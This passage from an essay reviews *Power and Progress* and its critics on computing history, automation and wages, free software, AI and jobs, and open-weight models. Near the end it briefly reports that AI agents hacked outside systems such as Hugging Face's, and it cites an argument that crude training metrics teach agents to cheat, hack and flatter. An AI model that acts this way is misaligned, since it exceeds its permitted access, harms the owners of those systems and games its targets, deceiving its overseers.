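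Chapter 9 of *Power and Progress* credits hypertext to the engineer Douglas Engelbart and leaves out Nelson, who coined the word. Engelbart deserves credit because, as Turner notes, his group built a system with working links between 1966 and 1968. But omitting Nelson matters more than the book's other slips, because he would have been its best evidence that a hacker hero could also champion ownership.

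Chapter 8 also calls Nelson a Northern Californian hacker, although he was living in Chicago when he published *Computer Lib* in 1974. Turner groups him with the Bay Area hackers too. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument, and if anything, Nelson's living in Chicago supports Acemoglu and Johnson's point that such ideas were widespread.

*Power and Progress* says that Gates and Allen produced a compiler for the Altair and then turned it into IBM's operating system. Altair BASIC was an interpreter, which carries out a program step by step, whereas a compiler translates the whole program first. That error is a technicality, but the other matters a little more. IBM's operating system did not grow out of BASIC; it was based on a program Microsoft bought from a small company in Seattle. The book's version makes Gates's move from hobbyists to corporations look like a single plan, when it depended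 on a later opportunity. Microsoft did end up supplying IBM, though, which is the fact the book's argument needs.

### The case that the promise came true

Barthold (2023), a lawyer at the advocacy group TechFreedom, does not discuss the hackers in *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, but he thinks much of what they hoped for has happened. He says that information technology has given ordinary people a louder voice at the expense of the old media, and that working-class Americans are rich by the standards of 50 years ago. He credits innovation that nobody planned or supervised for these gains.

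Barthold doubts that planners could have done better. Acemoglu and Johnson praise Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes, and condemn Kronos, whose software lets employers change workers' shifts at short notice. Barthold asks how developers could have produced one without the other, since both depended on similar advances in handling data.

The economics blogger Noah Smith is more worried about inequality but just as skeptical about steering technology. In Noahpinion's *Book review* (2024), he argues that Acemoglu and Johnson never show that companies have a "menu of technologies" to choose from. He finds no case in the book of a union or government making a company pick a different technology for its workers' benefit. The unions that demanded training in the 1960s were helping workers adapt to machines that employers had already chosen. He also doesn't trust anyone to predict which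 inventions will help. Leading experts once expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists rose.

Smith would rather raise workers' share of income afterward, through stronger bargaining rights or a wage subsidy paid for by taxing income from capital. A company would receive a larger subsidy if its technology let it hire more people or pay them better, so nobody would have to forecast anything. Acemoglu and Johnson want similar labor policies, and they concede in Chapter 11 that a tax on automation is not currently practical because automation is so hard to distinguish from other uses of digital tools.

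Smith goes too far, though, when he says that the book has no example of an inventor trying to help workers. Chapter 9 discusses Engelbart, who wanted computers to help people deal with complex problems, and whose group built the first mouse. The US Defense Department paid for much of his work from 1963 onward. Minitel is another case in which a government gave computing a different form. Neither government was acting mainly to help workers, and neither tried to calculate in advance how an invention would affect wages. These cases don't fully support the book's argument, but they show, more than Smith allows, that public money can open up a different path in computing.

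### Automation and pay since 1980

The most measurable disagreement is about wages. The book's estimate that automation caused most of the rise in inequality between groups of workers comes from a 2022 article by Acemoglu and Restrepo. They grouped American workers by characteristics such as sex, education and age, and scored each group on how much of its work machines had probably taken over. A group scored high if it had earned much of its pay from routine jobs in industries where automation later reduced labor's share of income.

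If one group earned 40 percent of its pay from routine work in car plants, and automation cut labor's share there by a fifth, a simplified version of its score would be 0.4 times 0.2, or 8 percent. A group with hardly any routine work would score close to zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that groups with high scores had much slower wage growth between 1980 and 2016, enough to explain at least half of the changes in the wage structure. They also tested rival explanations, including the decline of unions, and found that these explained little directly. That result fits poorly with Chapter 8, which gives weaker unions a large role, although the book also argues that strong unions would have discouraged automation.

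The method is good at showing which groups fell behind which others, but less good at explaining why typical pay grew so slowly, because comparing groups misses anything that affected them all equally. Smith's simpler explanation is that productivity also grew slowly.

The book's own figures suggest he is about half right. Annual growth in median pay was roughly two percentage points lower after 1980 than before 1973. If pay had kept up with output per worker, its growth would have dropped by only one point. The other point comes from median pay growing more slowly than productivity, which automation, weaker unions and trade help explain. This division is rough and assumes that pay would otherwise have followed productivity.

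Acemoglu and Johnson also blame automation for part of the productivity slowdown. They argue that companies spent heavily on replacing people and saved little by it, when they could have invented new tasks and products. Smith says he would gladly have read a book centered on that argument. The argument is harder to prove than the claim about wages, because it depends on what companies could have invented but didn't.

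Smith also writes that pay has largely kept pace with productivity. That is compatible with the book's figures, because total pay includes the salaries of the highest earners. Average pay rose from 1980 to 2018, but the wages of men with no more than a high school diploma fell by about 0.45 percent a year, or roughly 16 percent in all.

The effect of robots on jobs is a separate dispute. In a 2020 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced jobs and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. Smith lists six later or competing studies in which automation was associated with higher employment, including at companies in Canada, Spain, Japan and Finland. Most of these studies looked at the organizations that automated, so they do not contradict a finding about whole areas. A factory with new robots may win orders and hire people while its rival across town lays off workers.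 But one of the six, by Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann, examined local labor markets, using patents to measure automation, and found that it increased employment overall, though not everywhere.

The evidence on computers is more important for a chapter about them. Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute pointed out that Acemoglu and Restrepo had also measured the effect of spending on information technology in general. Smith reports that this spending had either no effect on jobs and wages or a positive one. That is hard to reconcile with Chapter 8's description of digital technologies as "the graveyard of shared prosperity". The book's theory could still be right, because the category includes both software that replaces bank clerks and software that helps architects draw, and their effects could cancel out. But then the fair conclusion is that some digital technologies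 hurt workers, which is a weaker claim than the chapter makes.

Smith's last piece of evidence is that wage inequality had been flat from the early 2010s to early 2024, when he wrote, even though companies kept automating. Ordinary workers' pay had lately risen faster than managers' pay. The book can partly explain this, since it says competition between employers raises wages, and employment was near a record high. But if a tight labor market could hold inequality steady for a decade while automation continued, the direction of technology was not the main influence on inequality in those years. Automation is a much better explanation for inequality in the three decades before.

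### Free software

The hackers had their clearest success with software. Streeter points out that while the press admired Apple in the 1980s, the people building the early computer networks were sharing programs with one another, often on military funding. Richard Stallman, an MIT hacker who attended the 1984 conference, had already set out to write a complete operating system that anyone could use and change. His license uses copyright to keep programs free. Anyone may copy and alter a program, but whoever distributes an altered version must release its source code on the same terms. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, adopted this license for Linux, the operating system core he first released in 1991. Linux now runs much of the internet, and Google built its Android phone software on it.

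Linux is a good answer to Gates's question about who could afford to work for nothing. Some programmers worked on it as volunteers, and many others drew salaries from companies that needed the software but had no interest in selling copies. They gave up the income that comes from restricting copies and still produced software that large corporations trusted.

Those corporations also gained the most from it. In 2019 IBM, the company the first hackers had despised, bought Red Hat, the best-known Linux business, for about $34 billion. Companies that rent out computing power also benefited from a gap in Stallman's license, which requires them to share their changes only if they distribute the program. A company that runs an altered version on its own machines and charges for access isn't distributing it, so it can keep the changes secret. Free software advocates wrote a stricter license to close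 this gap, and Google banned its engineers from using code released under it.

Free software is therefore evidence for both sides. Anyone can still read, change and run Linux, which is the freedom the MIT hackers cared about most, and no company can take that freedom away. But a program that costs nothing is worth more to a company that owns a hundred thousand servers than to a person who owns one.

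## The warning about AI and how it stands in 2026

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the people and companies who turned computers toward automation are now doing the same with AI. Chapter 8 ends with technology's leaders finding in AI a new tool for remaking society. Chapter 9 adds that the drive to automate and monitor work was well established before AI spread in the 2010s. The warning rests more on this continuity than on an analogy between AI and personal computers. The many differences between the two technologies don't refute it if the same kinds of companies are choosing what to build and unions are as weak as before.

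Power and Progress uses the hackers mainly to show that some people wanted something else. They return briefly in Chapter 11, which opens with a complaint from the first issue of People's Computer Company that computers were "used against people instead of for people". The chapter's examples of successful reform, however, are the Progressive movement of the early twentieth century, renewable energy and AIDS activism.

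### The AI illusion

In Chapter 9, Acemoglu and Johnson call this stage of the top-down vision the AI illusion, the belief that ever more intelligent machines, developed under the lead of talented entrepreneurs, will almost inevitably benefit everyone. They trace part of it to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine is intelligent if a questioner cannot tell it from a person. Researchers who measure progress by how many human tasks a machine can match will tend to build machines that replace people. Hardly anyone calls a pocket calculator intelligent, yet it does sums that most people can't do in their heads.

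In their view, the result is often more so-so automation, such as self-checkout kiosks. People are already good at most of what they do, so a machine that merely takes over a task may save a company very little. A big productivity gain can create jobs elsewhere, because prices fall and customers spend the savings on other things. So-so automation eliminates the job but produces hardly any savings to spend.

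Acemoglu later put numbers on this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would affect about 4.6 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and make them about 14 percent cheaper. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66 percent over the decade. The result depends almost entirely on those two estimates. If AI took on 40 percent of tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 20 percent.

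### Machine usefulness

Acemoglu and Johnson would replace the goal of machine intelligence with machine usefulness, judging machines by how well they serve human aims. They take the idea from three Americans. Norbert Wiener warned in the 1940s that anyone competing with automatic machines would in effect be competing with slave labor. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued in 1960 that computers were fast and accurate while people were flexible, so the two should work as partners. Douglas Engelbart built tools for such a partnership and demonstrated them at a conference in 1968.

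Chapter 9 lists four ways for machines to be useful. They can make people better at their current work, create new tasks, supply better information for decisions, or bring people together through new platforms and markets. The fishing ports of Kerala in southern India illustrate the last of these. Boats used to land their catch at their usual beaches. Some beaches had more fish than buyers, so the price fell to nothing and the catch rotted, while buyers a few kilometers away went without. Mobile phones arrived from 1997, and crews began to call ahead to find out where their fish would sell. Waste fell sharply, and prices on different beaches moved closer together. The economist Robert Jensen found in *The Digital Provide* (2007) that fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent while consumers paid about 4 percent less.

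The phones did not replace any workers, but they did little to decentralize control, because the fishermen owned only their handsets while telephone companies owned the network. Machine usefulness is therefore a different goal from the hackers' goal of decentralization, since a tool can help its user and still belong to someone else.

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2024), in *The AI We Deserve*, wanted a more radical alternative. He asked what kind of computing might have emerged without the Cold War and complained that critics of AI rarely describe what they would build instead. His main example is Warren Brodey, a psychiatrist whose small Boston laboratory in the late 1960s tried to make machines that helped people discover new interests, while most engineers wanted machines that did a fixed task faster. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, agreed with Morozov that AI's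 origins do not condemn it, but they saw the problem in the closed corporate ecosystem that now produces it, a view closer to that of *Power and Progress*. Morozov has since argued with other writers, in an exchange published by The Ideas Letter, over whether AI is a tool that a better society could simply redirect or a force that changes what people value. Acemoglu and Johnson assume that it can be redirected.

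### The book's remedies

*Power and Progress* proposes doing this in three steps, modeled on the Progressives. Journalists such as Ida Tarbell first changed what Americans considered acceptable for companies to do, then a broad movement organized, and legislation followed. The book's modern example is renewable energy. In the mid-2000s, solar power cost more than twenty times as much as power from fossil fuels. Campaigners changed public opinion, governments paid for research and installation, and by the time the book came out, solar was often cheaper.

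For AI, Acemoglu and Johnson's first step is to change the narrative so that the public asks whom a technology helps instead of admiring its inventors. They want large investors to ask companies the same question. The second step is to rebuild countervailing powers, including unions that organize whole industries instead of single workplaces. The third is policy, and Chapter 11 recommends subsidies for tools that complement workers, more equal taxes on labor and equipment, support for training, a tax on digital advertising, and the breakup of the largest technology companies.

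*Power and Progress* cautions that if regulators separated Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook, all three companies would still have the same reason to hold people's attention and sell advertisements. Competition makes room for other kinds of technology but doesn't ensure that anyone will build them.

The subsidies have the same problem as a tax on automation. Officials can measure a power station's carbon emissions, but they cannot easily tell whether a piece of software complements people or replaces them. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest watching labor's share of income where companies adopt the software, since automation usually lowers it. But that share changes only after the software is in use.

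### What AI progress has overtaken

Chapter 9 claims that AI "fails in most of what it promises" and that nothing suggests human-level general intelligence is close. Neither judgment holds in December 2026. AI systems now work alone on software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Acemoglu and Johnson argued that systems built on statistical patterns would struggle with unfamiliar situations, and gave city driving as an example because it takes so much social judgment. Three years later, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes driverless taxis spreading across American cities and possibly ending the work of ride-hailing drivers.

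Acemoglu has changed his forecast less than one might expect given these events. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) carried in translation, he expects AI to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. He compares AI with speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers got little from the technology for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor compatibility and products aimed at the wrong market. He also told *Fortune* (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

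The comparison shows that a capable technology can spread slowly. It is weaker evidence that AI will, because AI, unlike a dictation program, can help companies install it by writing the software that connects it to their systems. The February paper also calls AGI "distant", a claim that looks much less certain now than when the paper appeared.

If AI turns out to be extremely productive, the argument from so-so automation fails, because it depends on AI saving little. But the argument about power gets stronger. In the past, workers displaced by machines eventually found new tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI can learn the new tasks too, hiring one more person adds little to a company's output, however rich the company becomes. Workers also lose their best bargaining tool, since a strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers.

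People could still gain as consumers from very cheap goods and services, or as citizens if governments taxed the owners of AI and shared the proceeds. Chapter 11, however, calls a universal basic income, one way to share such proceeds, "defeatist" because it accepts a future with little work. That criticism makes sense if society can still choose to create good jobs, but much less sense if it can't.

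### What AI has done to jobs so far

The best-known evidence comes from two American studies that at first seem to conflict. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the most experienced gained hardly anything. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

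This is machine usefulness of the first kind, and it helped beginners who had jobs. But if the number of customers with problems stays the same, a company whose agents work 14 percent faster needs only 88 agents to do the work of 100.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, looked at employment itself, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After generative AI spread in late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers compared jobs within the same companies, so a general hiring freeze at a struggling firm cannot easily explain the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly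 use AI to automate tasks, not to help with them, as Acemoglu and Johnson would predict.

It isn't proof that AI is the cause, because software companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a company that regrets its hiring may cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no such damage in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1 percent. Acemoglu also sees little sign of mass displacement. According to Digital Today's report on an interview he gave *MIT Technology Review* in May 2026, he pointed to studies that found no clear effect on employment or layoffs. But the Danish and ADP studies cover a period before today's strongest models existed, so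 neither is much of a guide to those models' effects.

### Pro-worker AI

The February 2026 paper is Acemoglu and Johnson's fullest account of what they want instead. They and Autor call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable, and they illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives an untrained person exact instructions, which makes repairs cheaper but means airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, a new field with few existing workers to displace.

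Only the third is unambiguously good for workers by the paper's definition, because it creates new expert tasks. The customer-support assistant resembles the second. It passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else, which helped beginners and made the best agents stand out less. The paper also objects to companies training AI on their employees' expertise without paying for it, and proposes legal protection for that expertise.

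In a simpler real case from the paper, couriers with impaired hearing at a Chinese delivery platform got worse reviews because they had to telephone customers to get into buildings. In 2024 the platform added a tool that turned their typing into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers went on to outperform their colleagues, as one might expect given their greater experience.

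After reading the paper, the economist Joshua Gans was still not sure what pro-worker AI is. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against an attack by *The Economist* but also finds his proposals too vague. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence for this complaint. They praise an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results by camera, and they criticize the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. But they concede that the two are probably much the same technology and differ in the employer's intent. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaning assistant the way Amazon uses its app.

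If so, a government can't get pro-worker AI by subsidizing the right software alone. Someone in the workplace also has to be able to stop the employer from changing how it is used. This makes countervailing powers more important than the direction of technology, and they are the more convincing half of the book's program.

### Personal computers and AI compared

Personal computers were expensive to buy and cheap to develop, and AI is the reverse. Felsenstein's Sol-20 kit cost well over $5,000 in today's money, but a handful of people could design such a machine or write the software for it. Today anyone with a phone can use a capable AI model for little or nothing, and more than a billion people do, but only a few companies and governments can afford the huge data centers needed to build one of the strongest models. A hobbyist in 1976 could become a competitor in the computer industry, while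 a person in 2026 can use AI to start a business but not to rival the company that supplies it.

Control over the running system has also moved from users to companies. The owner of a Sol computer could read its circuit diagrams and run any program on it for as long as the parts lasted. Most people who use AI send their requests to a company's computers, and the company can record those requests, change the model overnight or cut off access. In this respect AI is closer to the mainframe behind Community Memory than to any computer at Homebrew, although volunteers, not a company, ran Community Memory.

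The third difference is that workers are less able to push back. American unions represent a much smaller share of workers than they did when the personal computer appeared. Strong unions can still matter. Hollywood's screenwriters had accepted word processors without a fight because those only saved them time, but in 2023 they went on strike, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use it. Few other occupations are so well organized. Acemoglu told a Toronto audience in April 2026 that slow automation would be "good news if you want to actually do regulation", according to Hemmadi (2026), since it would leave time to bring very powerful companies under democratic control.

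### Open-weight models and the danger of spreading AI

Open-weight models are the closest thing today to the hackers' ideal, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware. Users can modify the models, keep their conversations private and continue using them if the developer goes bankrupt. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind those of the leading companies. That delay hardly matters to a teacher or a small business, since last spring's best model is still very good. It matters much more in a contest, such as finding flaws in software before an attacker does or using AI to develop better AI. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, and public access to other models doesn't remove that advantage.

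Open weights also depend on the generosity of the companies that publish them. A volunteer can improve Linux a few lines at a time, but downloading a model does not give anyone the means to train its successor. If those companies stopped publishing weights, users would keep the models they had but gradually fall behind.

A more serious objection is that some capabilities should not spread. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous in the wrong hands, and once people have copied its weights, the developer can't recall them or stop someone from training away the safeguards. Agents developed by OpenAI and Anthropic have already hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) blames training methods that reward agents for meeting crude targets, and wants models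 kept to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

So a leading critic of concentrated power now favors restricting what people can do with AI. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replies that such restrictions would leave experimentation to a few, and that the public would never have come to know AI if companies had imposed them from the start. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with the harms people cause. That works for mistakes that someone can correct afterward, but it is a poor policy for an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

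Acemoglu could give a better answer, because control over a technology can be spread without spreading the technology itself. In the same exchange he argues that if AI will shape a democratic society's future, democratic institutions should decide its direction. Regulators can inspect a dangerous model, courts can hold its owner liable and unions can bargain over its use without anyone publishing its weights. The hackers said little about this kind of control because they distrusted all central authority. But such control works only if the institutions are independent of the companies and understand what they are inspecting, and Acemoglu and colleagues say that the American government currently lacks the expertise.
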